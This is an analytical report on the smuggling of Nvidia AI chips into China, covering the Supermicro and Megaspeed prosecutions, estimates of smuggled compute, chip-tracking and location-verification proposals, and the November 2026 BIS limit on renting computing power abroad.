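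The change is a sensible response to the reporting, but it means the model cannot show whether the ban increased smuggling. The model estimates larger sales in those months because Epoch AI assumed larger sellers. Gate of the Era may have been just as big in March, before the Financial Times began its count. If so, the estimate jumps in April because the count began then.

The same problem affects Epoch AI's quarterly figures. For 2024, it divided the annual total according to how many H100s Nvidia produced one quarter earlier, which puts about 18% of the chips in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The steady growth over the year therefore comes from Nvidia's production, not from data on what smugglers sold in each quarter. For 2025, Epoch AI divided the total using the periods before, during and after the ban.

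Testing the ban's effect would require counting the same sellers' stock or sales the same way before, during and after it. The fall in demand that Epoch AI reported in July 2025, when the US government lifted the restrictions, is better evidence because it did not come from the model.

### Smuggled chips in China's total supply

ChinaTalk also estimated China's other sources of computing power, which makes it possible to put the smuggled total in context.

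| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

On Epoch AI's median, smugglers supplied about 1.4 times as much computing power as lawful imports did, and a third of everything inside China:

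660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 460,000 + 904,000) ≈ 33%

The share is 18% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 54% at the high end. It is 25% with ChinaTalk's own figure for smuggling.

These shares probably understate how much smuggled chips matter for training. Almost half the lawful imports were H20s, which companies bought mainly to run models, and Chinese developers have found domestic chips hard to train on. Grunewald and Fist found a similar difference for 2024, when smuggled chips made up a median of 10% of China's new capacity for training and 6% of its new capacity for running models. However, Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so some may be hard to use in large clusters, according to ChinaTalk.

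ChinaTalk estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips. A companion article reached nearly the same number by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. This agreement supports the total more than the smuggling figure, because replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 with Epoch AI's 660,000 would raise the total by only 7%, far less than the margin of error in either article.

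Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The share is 52% according to ChinaTalk's figures.

The estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's supply, based on the Epoch AI figure of 20 million H100e cited by ChinaTalk, or a little over 4% based on the older figure of 15 million. The world total is uncertain by more than the amount smuggled. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction of an error that had inflated its estimate of chip ownership by about a million H100e.

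Two weeks later, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data for the first time. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Including them raises the share to about 8%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

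## 2026: the prosecutions and the proposals to track chips after sale

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors linked the two largest known smuggling cases, which involve Supermicro's servers and Megaspeed's imports. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes charges against three men for sending servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers.

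The table covers the main cases, but there are several smaller ones. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. An indictment or complaint is an accusation, while a guilty plea is a conviction.

| Defendants | What prosecutors allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (New York) | A Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million of them went to China | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; Chang is a fugitive |
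| Shao, with Liaw and Chang (New York) | An order for more than 1,000 servers, meant for Megaspeed | Indictment unsealed December 8, 2026; Shao is a fugitive |
| Lui (California) | Smuggling of more than $300 million of servers | Indictment and arrest, October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both unsuccessful | Charges, March 2026 |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen (Florida) | 400 A100s shipped, two more attempts stopped | Charges, November 2025 |
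| Geng and Yang (California) | Export of chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Complaint, August 2025 |

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the fullest account of these schemes. Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro cofounder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, with help from Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. They say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and forwarded servers to China in unmarked boxes.

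The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors expressly trace at least $510 million of it to China, all in shipments between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI counts the full $2.5 billion as 141,000 H100e, so the traced part comes to:

141,000 × 510 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 29,000 H100e

One group allegedly moved about two-thirds as much computing power in a few weeks as the Financial Times found on sale across China in three months of the same year.

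The dates fall between two rule changes. The US government began requiring a license for the H20 in April, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have required one for large orders from Southeast Asia after May 15. The first change could have raised prices in China, and the second gave anyone with a Southeast Asian buyer a reason to hurry. Either could explain the rush, but prosecutors say only that the scheme grew "more brazen over time". The scheme also began long before both changes. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates its start to around October 2023, when BIS restricted the A800 and H800.

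Supermicro audited the Southeast Asian company in August 2025, about three months after those shipments. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had by then filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of the missing servers, and that they later set out some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked.

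The check at the point of sale failed first, because Supermicro's compliance staff relied on false documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the final user. Two of the people accused of arranging those documents worked for Supermicro. Later inspections could have found the problem only if someone had switched on the servers or opened them.

Sun's plea on October 8 covered four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in March that it was cooperating and that the defendants had acted against its policies, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

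### How Megaspeed bought its chips

Megaspeed had little money or experience when it began buying chips on a large scale. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists warning signs that Nvidia may have ignored. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers abroad, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and had never run a data center. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet Alibaba signed up as its main customer, billions of dollars in financing followed, and suppliers shipped it chips without a license because it was Singaporean on paper.

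C4ADS reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and has owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips, which works out to about $34,000 per chip, a normal price for the period. The two figures are therefore consistent, although both may come from the same customs records. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or with another lawful owner. The government has not published a count.

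The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.

Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Commerce investigators' work suddenly stopped. A week later, the Commerce and Justice departments complained of inaccurate reporting and said the Justice Department had taken over the criminal investigation after the June inspection. Both accounts could be true, since a handover might look like a halt to the investigators who gave up the case. Almost 18 months passed between the inspection and the first known charges connected to Megaspeed.

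Those charges are against Liaw, Chang and Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive. Prosecutors say one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. According to Inquisitr's summary of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff stopped sales to Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and told him Megaspeed was the real buyer. If each server held eight chips, that order alone was for more than 8,000 chips.

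In this case the seller's screening worked, but one of its senior executives allegedly got around it. Megaspeed, which is not a defendant, says it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry. The indictment does not accuse Alice Huang of wrongdoing.

Nvidia's "no sell" list had a similar weakness. McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Sellers do not need a license to supply Aivres, because the rules do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

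### Smaller cases and failed orders

In the California case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork and sent the servers through third countries. An FBI official said that he had sold them to the Chinese government. If these allegations are true, the check on export paperwork failed, and nobody confirmed where the servers ended up.

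The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a plan by Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The three allegedly began in May 2023, according to court records cited in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). That October, English placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which would have needed a license. The seller's compliance controls stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

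This is evidence about what caused smuggling. The three were allegedly looking for thousands of servers five months before BIS restricted the A800 and H800, so some people expected large profits even while Chinese buyers still had a good lawful alternative. In a draft sales pitch from March 2024, Kelly allegedly called the business "lucrative" and promised millions in profit per order. But the expectations of a few brokers do not show that buyers in China were ready to pay for thousands of smuggled servers in May 2023.

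The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names four defendants in the Florida case, who allegedly used a fake real estate company in Tampa as a front. Gerut reports that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Together, those chips have only about as much total processing performance (TPP) as 126 H100s. Investigators stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. In the other California case, the Justice Department accuses Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of knowingly exporting restricted chips, according to *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

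C4ADS also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutions that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. The chips were small items in contracts worth millions, and the suppliers were uncredentialed companies. No American check reaches sales like these, which take place wholly inside China.

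### Huang's testimony

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026) reports that he blamed "sources of leakages" along a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

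In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade the export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes an exchange in which Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. Huang replied that his earlier statements were not a lie, because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Asked why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, he said Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes.

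Those two answers are consistent only if a customer's reluctance to open boxes does not count as evidence of diversion. Nvidia took that reluctance seriously enough to drop a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its hardware, yet it repeated that it had no evidence of diversion when the Financial Times published its investigation that summer. Huang also told the senators that he probably learned around 2025 that smuggling was possible.

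McGuire thought the main purpose of the hearings was to establish how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, but Huang would not or could not say. Congress also did not learn who at Nvidia was responsible for preventing this. According to lawmakers, Huang said the general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

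### Whether BIS can inspect more sites

BIS's enforcement budget has grown since 2024, when it was $55 million. Gerut reported in May 2026 that Congress had approved another $44 million for work against illegal technology exports, with provisions for officers in Taiwan and Finland. For 2027, the administration wanted $450 million for the whole agency, a tenth of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware. The agency would have 1,077 positions, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls.

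Random checks like those CNAS proposed need very few chips when a single company has a large gap. Suppose inspectors had a list of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips and asked to see ten of them. If only 86,000 were there, the chance that all ten would be present is:

(86 ÷ 136)^10 ≈ 1%

If a fifth of a company's servers were missing, roughly the share that prosecutors trace to China in the Supermicro case, 20 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing server. Inspectors would have to confirm that each machine worked and that its internal identity matched the list, because the defendants in that case allegedly put real labels on replicas.

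An officer who visited two sites a week could cover about 100 a year, so ten officers could cover 1,000. If Congress pays for the new positions, BIS should be able to keep up with the number of large data centers. Getting access may be harder. American officials need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a site, as they had in Singapore, and they need to arrive before the chips leave. In the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers went to China within weeks, and the indictment came ten months later. David Rybicki, a lawyer quoted by Gerut, says most investigations take years.

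Fines may not make up for the low chance of getting caught. In February 2026 BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of goods, or twice their value. Suppose a chip smuggler faced the same rate. With the 1.3-fold markup of 2024, the profit is 30% of the purchase cost, and a 15% chance of a fine cancels it:

0.30 ÷ 2.00 = 15%

At the October 2026 asking price, 4.6 times the US price, the profit is 360% of the purchase cost. A fine of 200% would still leave a profit, even if the smuggler were certain to pay it. Those asking prices probably exceed real sale prices, and prison is a further deterrent for people within reach of American courts. Liaw faces up to 20 years on the most serious count. But the calculation supports what Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors gray markets, told Gerut: the controls have created an artificial scarcity,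 and "the money is just too good".

### Records of who owns each chip

CNAS's 2023 proposal for a chip registry would give inspectors the list they need. Manufacturers already put serial numbers on their products, so the registry would take modest technical work, and random checks would be cheap. Sellers would have to report every resale, which they do not do now. Huang told senators that he could not be accountable for which companies his customers sold to. With a registry, Nvidia or BIS could at least see that Megaspeed was still receiving chips from other customers.

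A registry lists who is supposed to have each chip but can't confirm that they still have it. The company in the Supermicro case would have been listed as the lawful owner of every server it had already sent away. Shell companies can also disappear before an inspector visits.

CNAS proposed making owners mail in selected chips. This would have exposed the replica servers, which contain no working chips to send. It is less practical for a 72-chip rack, where removing one chip interrupts a system worth millions of dollars.

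### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

A faster way is to ask the chip itself. A trusted server sends a random number over the internet, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

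A reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometers away. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds at best. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore, could reply in 3 milliseconds under ideal conditions. Bends in the cables, routers and the signing itself add time, but the gap between 3 and 20 milliseconds is large enough to allow for these delays.

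The method works because no signal can travel faster than light. A dishonest owner can delay the chip's answer to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A quick answer therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little because the network may be busy. The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 kilometers from China, a distance that adds just 1.5 milliseconds to the response time.

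Renting 200 trusted servers at $200 a month each would cost $480,000 a year, less than the US price of one B300 server. Most of the total cost would come from writing secure software and following up false alarms. If 1% of a million compliant chips failed a check because of network trouble, officials would have 10,000 chips to investigate. Repeating the test over several days would clear most of them.

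The main technical risk is that someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses another device to respond in its place. A more ordinary problem is that chips may not respond at all. Smugglers would not connect a chip in Shenzhen to the checking system, and some lawful data centers keep their clusters off the internet for security. The check would then show that a particular buyer's chips had stopped responding, but not where they were. That could still be useful, since weekly checks might have prompted questions about the first servers to vanish in April 2025 before the last ones left in May.

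Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and can indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia would not elaborate at the time on whether the software could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed the software to help prevent smuggling.

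The software adds little cost for customers who already want to monitor their machines. But a smuggler has no reason to run it unless Nvidia or the government makes it a condition of sale. Nvidia would also be checking on its own paying customers. Voluntary use could still help if most honest operators took part, because inspectors could then concentrate on the rest.

### Features built into the chip

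A location check can reveal that a chip is missing but doesn't stop the chip from working. Designers could make chips that slow down or stop unless they receive a signed permit from time to time, which would leave smugglers with little to sell. Designers could also limit how many other chips each one can link to, along the lines of a proposal BIS put to the public in 2023, so that smuggled chips could run models but not form a large training cluster.

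These features are the least ready of the proposals. Designers have to plan them years before a chip goes on sale, and can't add new circuits to the millions of chips already in use. The cost per chip might be small, but a mistake could affect every customer. Anyone who stole the signing keys could shut down lawful data centers, and foreign governments would have to trust the US government not to do so in a dispute. Nvidia made this argument publicly in 2025, saying that kill switches and back doors would help hackers. The objection is strong against permits but much weaker against location checks, which don't require the ability to turn a chip off.

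### The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's summary, which draws on MIT Technology Review, the draft would require a mechanism to track where advanced chips are, through facility inspections, company statements, or signals of the kind described above. The law's effect would depend on which methods BIS accepted, since a company's statement about its own chips is the kind of evidence that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly falsified.

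The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own technical staff told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is impossible, but it is fair to call the tracking untested against a determined smuggler.

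An Nvidia spokesperson also told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company does not support diverted systems, but the lack of support evidently did not deter the buyers of $510 million worth of servers.

The AI Overwatch Act, which deals with lawful sales, would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The H200 is a generation older, and BIS could still license it case by case. The Commerce Department does not currently offer case-by-case review for Blackwells, so in the short run the act would mainly prevent the current president from changing his mind, as he did on the H20 and the H200.

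Huang objects, as he did over the H200, that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei an opening. Supporters can again reply that Huawei already sells all the chips it can make.

The AI Overwatch Act would keep lawful Blackwells out of China, which would help preserve the high prices smugglers can charge there. The Chip Security Act would make smuggling riskier if BIS had the staff to follow up when chips went missing. Passing the AI Overwatch Act without properly enforcing the Chip Security Act would leave smuggling as profitable as it is now.

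The Megaspeed affair improved both bills' prospects. On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described them and a third measure, the Match Act, as candidates for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to add the three measures. All three were in the House text by December 8, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the package within days and send it to the president for signature.

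## November 2026: the limit on computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia from China by renting it over the internet. A location check would not flag the rental, because the chip is where its owner said it would be. The owner may also have bought the chip lawfully. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring a license for large rentals of this kind.

### Why Chinese companies rented

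Renting gave Chinese companies access to chips they could not lawfully import, including the 72-chip Blackwell racks that are hard to smuggle. The chips came with Nvidia's support and a building that could power and cool them.

Renting was also cheap compared with buying on the gray market. If a B300 server costs $550,000 and runs constantly for four years, the purchase price works out at about $2 per chip per hour. At $2.5 million, the October asking price in Shenzhen, it works out at almost $9. A data center operator also has to cover electricity, staff and profit, but could charge well over $2 before renting became more expensive than buying a smuggled server.

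ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100e of computing power abroad, 36% of their estimated total and more than they got from any one of domestic chips, lawful imports or smuggling. Officials knew about the practice well before they restricted it. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich said that ByteDance was using "huge clusters outside of China" and that BIS had little capacity to check data centers.

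### Why renting was generally lawful

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. The customer sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays with its owner.

BIS accepted this reasoning in January 2009, when it advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions came before 2017, when Nvidia first built circuits for matrix multiplication into a chip.

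After November 2023, a seller therefore needed a license to supply H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but generally did not need one to supply them to a Malaysian company that rented them to that subsidiary.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says the new rule treats remote access as an export. Wiley reads it more narrowly, as a large exception to BIS's old position rather than a reversal. The license requirement still applies to the chip. A seller needs a license to ship chips to a data center that will serve Chinese customers on a large scale, and an operator needs one to start using its existing chips for that purpose.

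### What now needs a license

The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". It applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. A license is required when the seller or owner knows that a data center will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed group that includes China.

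Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company. The chips' combined TPP is 700 × 15,832, or about 11.1 million, so the operator needs no license. If the company rents 800 instead, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs one.

Splitting 800 of those chips evenly between two buildings would not necessarily keep an operator under the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

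BIS also tried to close several simpler ways around the limit:

- Indirect access counts, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by renting through a reseller.
- The requirement follows the chip if its use changes later, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.
- Building the chip into a foreign-made server makes no difference. For many other goods, US rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

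Officials review applications case by case, whereas an application to ship a B300 to China itself faces a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting B300s in Malaysia than in China.

Data centers that already supplied more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, they "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that will need Nvidia's next generation of chips. Certain shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive until December 21, 2026.

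### The exception for recommender systems

The limit does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS judged that these do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exception matters to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations.

It is also hard to police. The same H100 can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator can ask its customer for a written promise, but checking it would require inspecting the customer's software or how the chips exchange data. A Chinese company with a large recommender cluster abroad would be tempted to use the cluster's spare hours for something else.

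### Licenses for five more countries

The November rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Local buyers in Singapore and Malaysia could previously order chips without a license. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

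Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from these country licenses if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The rental limit still applies to these companies. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one to rent a thousand H100s there to Alibaba. A Malaysian competitor needs a license to bring in the chips, whoever its customers are.

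The country licenses also help enforce the rental limit. Without them, BIS might learn about a new data center only after it had filled up with Chinese customers. The Megaspeed case shows why a buyer's promise is not enough. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials opened an inquiry after a request from the FBI, raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026, and found unused server racks without the chips.

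### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit is small by the standards of a modern data center:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A cluster of 758 H100s needs a little over one megawatt, assuming the 1.5 kilowatts per chip of xAI's first Colossus site. Four full 72-chip racks of B200-class chips fit under the limit, but five do not. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, so a data center reaches the limit at about 214 chips, just under three racks.

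BIS's stated aim is to control computing power that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". For training, the limit is far lower than this aim would seem to require. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

With the number of chips the limit allows, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, 43 times the limit. The permitted chips could still train a smaller model, using 3 × 10^24 operations, in less than four months.

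The limit makes more sense for running models. 758 H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits could produce about 2.1 million tokens a second, assuming they reach 20% of peak speed because of time spent reading memory. That is enough to serve 43,000 users at once at 50 tokens a second each, which could be useful to an intelligence agency or a mid-sized company but would be much too small for ByteDance.

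A low limit also makes it less useful to divide a large rental among many suppliers. If BIS had set the limit at 32,500 H100s, three data centers just under it could have supplied almost 100,000. With the actual limit, three can supply about 2,300. Replacing the 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies are thought to rent would take more than 1,350 data centers under the limit.

The AI Diffusion Rule had been much looser. Under it, buyers in partner countries only had to promise not to rent out enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations. BIS has replaced that with a limit that most serious AI developers would exceed before starting a large run, since they also need chips for experiments and for customers.

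### Three places to put a threshold

BIS can set a threshold for each chip, as it did in 2022 and 2023, or for each data center, as it did in November 2026. Other laws set a threshold for each training run. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. California and New York use 10^26 in their laws on the most advanced models, as did the control on model weights that BIS removed in November.

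| | Each chip | Each data center | Each training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | TPP of 4,800 | 12 million TPP for Chinese customers | 10^25 or 10^26 operations |
| Who has the figures | Manufacturer | Operator | Developer |
| Faster chips | Stricter compared with the best chips | Stricter compared with the largest sites | More developers reach it |
| Better algorithms | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
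| Training across several sites | No effect | Easier to avoid | No effect on the total, but harder to check |
| More computing spent on running models | Weaker if memory is left out | Still counts | Does not count |

A threshold for each chip is the easiest to check, because an exporter can read the numbers from a datasheet before shipping. It limits the quality of the chips but not how many a company can buy. A threshold for each training run is closer to what governments care about, the capability of the finished model. However, nobody can add up the operations until the developer has done the training, and outsiders depend on the developer's records.

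The data center threshold comes between these two. It limits the number of chips rented to each customer, which the operator knows without relying on what the customer says about a particular training run. However, the operator can be wrong about who the customer is.

### Faster chips

Faster chips make a fixed limit on each chip stricter, as happened with the October 2023 limits. The rental limit is instead set in TPP, which adds up computing power, so a customer renting faster chips gets fewer of them but roughly the same total. The newest chips are an exception, as they were under the Diffusion Rule's national limits. The rental limit allows 214 B300s, which at 8 bits equal only about 535 H100s.

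The fixed limit shrinks relative to the largest cluster as that cluster grows. In July 2026, 758 H100s equaled about 0.07% of Colossus 2's computing power. If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the same number of chips will equal about 0.02% of it by July 2027.

Thresholds for training runs, by contrast, cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper, because more of them can afford a run of 10^26 operations. A threshold that once applied to only a few leading developers can eventually apply to many ordinary ones unless lawmakers raise it.

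### Better algorithms

Better training methods weaken all three, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that first took 10^26 operations takes only 10^25 after:

ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months

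A run that would have taken ten years on 758 H100s would then take about one year. The resulting model would no longer be at the frontier, but would be as dangerous as the frontier model was 15 months earlier. This is a good reason to set the rental limit lower than current training runs require.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. BIS's control on model weights, which had a threshold of 10^26 operations, would have exempted these models if it had been in force.

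California's definition of a frontier model would also exclude them. The European threshold is ten times lower and may still cover them, but Kaplan's statement gives no exact totals.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could therefore have wrongly concluded that these models were above the threshold. The Commerce Department avoided the problem in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models without relying on a count of operations.

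Computing power is still important. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers run many experiments before they settle on a training method, and these don't count toward the final run. A limit on the chips a company can use restricts the experiments too, but a threshold for the training run does not.

### Training across several sites

A Chinese developer could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators and try to train one model on all of it. Together the ten sites could perform 10^26 operations in a little over a year.

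The difficulty is the connection between the sites. For the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each site must send 140 gigabytes of corrections, which takes 112 seconds over an internet link of 10 gigabits a second. If each site processes 4 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes only about 5.6 seconds, so exchanging corrections after every step would leave the chips idle about 95% of the time.

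Developers can avoid most of this delay by having each site train its own copy of the model and combining the copies only occasionally. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites compute for about 47 minutes and then exchange data for two, which adds 4% to the training time. The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes some of the work less useful, so a real run would take longer than this estimate.

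If one operator ran all ten sites this way, BIS could probably treat them as linked. That would be harder if the operators were unrelated and only the customer connected the sites. The rule depends on what the operator knows, and each operator would see a rental below the limit and might reasonably know nothing about the other nine rentals.

A threshold for the training run handles this better in principle, because it counts operations wherever they take place. But to enforce it, a regulator would have to collect records from ten companies in several countries or trust the developer.

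### More computing spent on running models

Developers increasingly get better answers by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer. Training thresholds don't count this computation, so a model can stay under 10^25 or 10^26 operations while its owner uses far more computing power to run it.

The rental limit applies whether the customer trains a model or runs one, which is its clearest advantage over a training threshold. But it counts only TPP and not memory speed, the same weakness that let Nvidia build the H20. An operator can replace a customer's 758 H100s with 758 H200s, which have the same TPP but 43% faster memory, and stay within the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security had included a memory limit in its January 2026 policy on sales to China.

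### Whether past rentals broke the law

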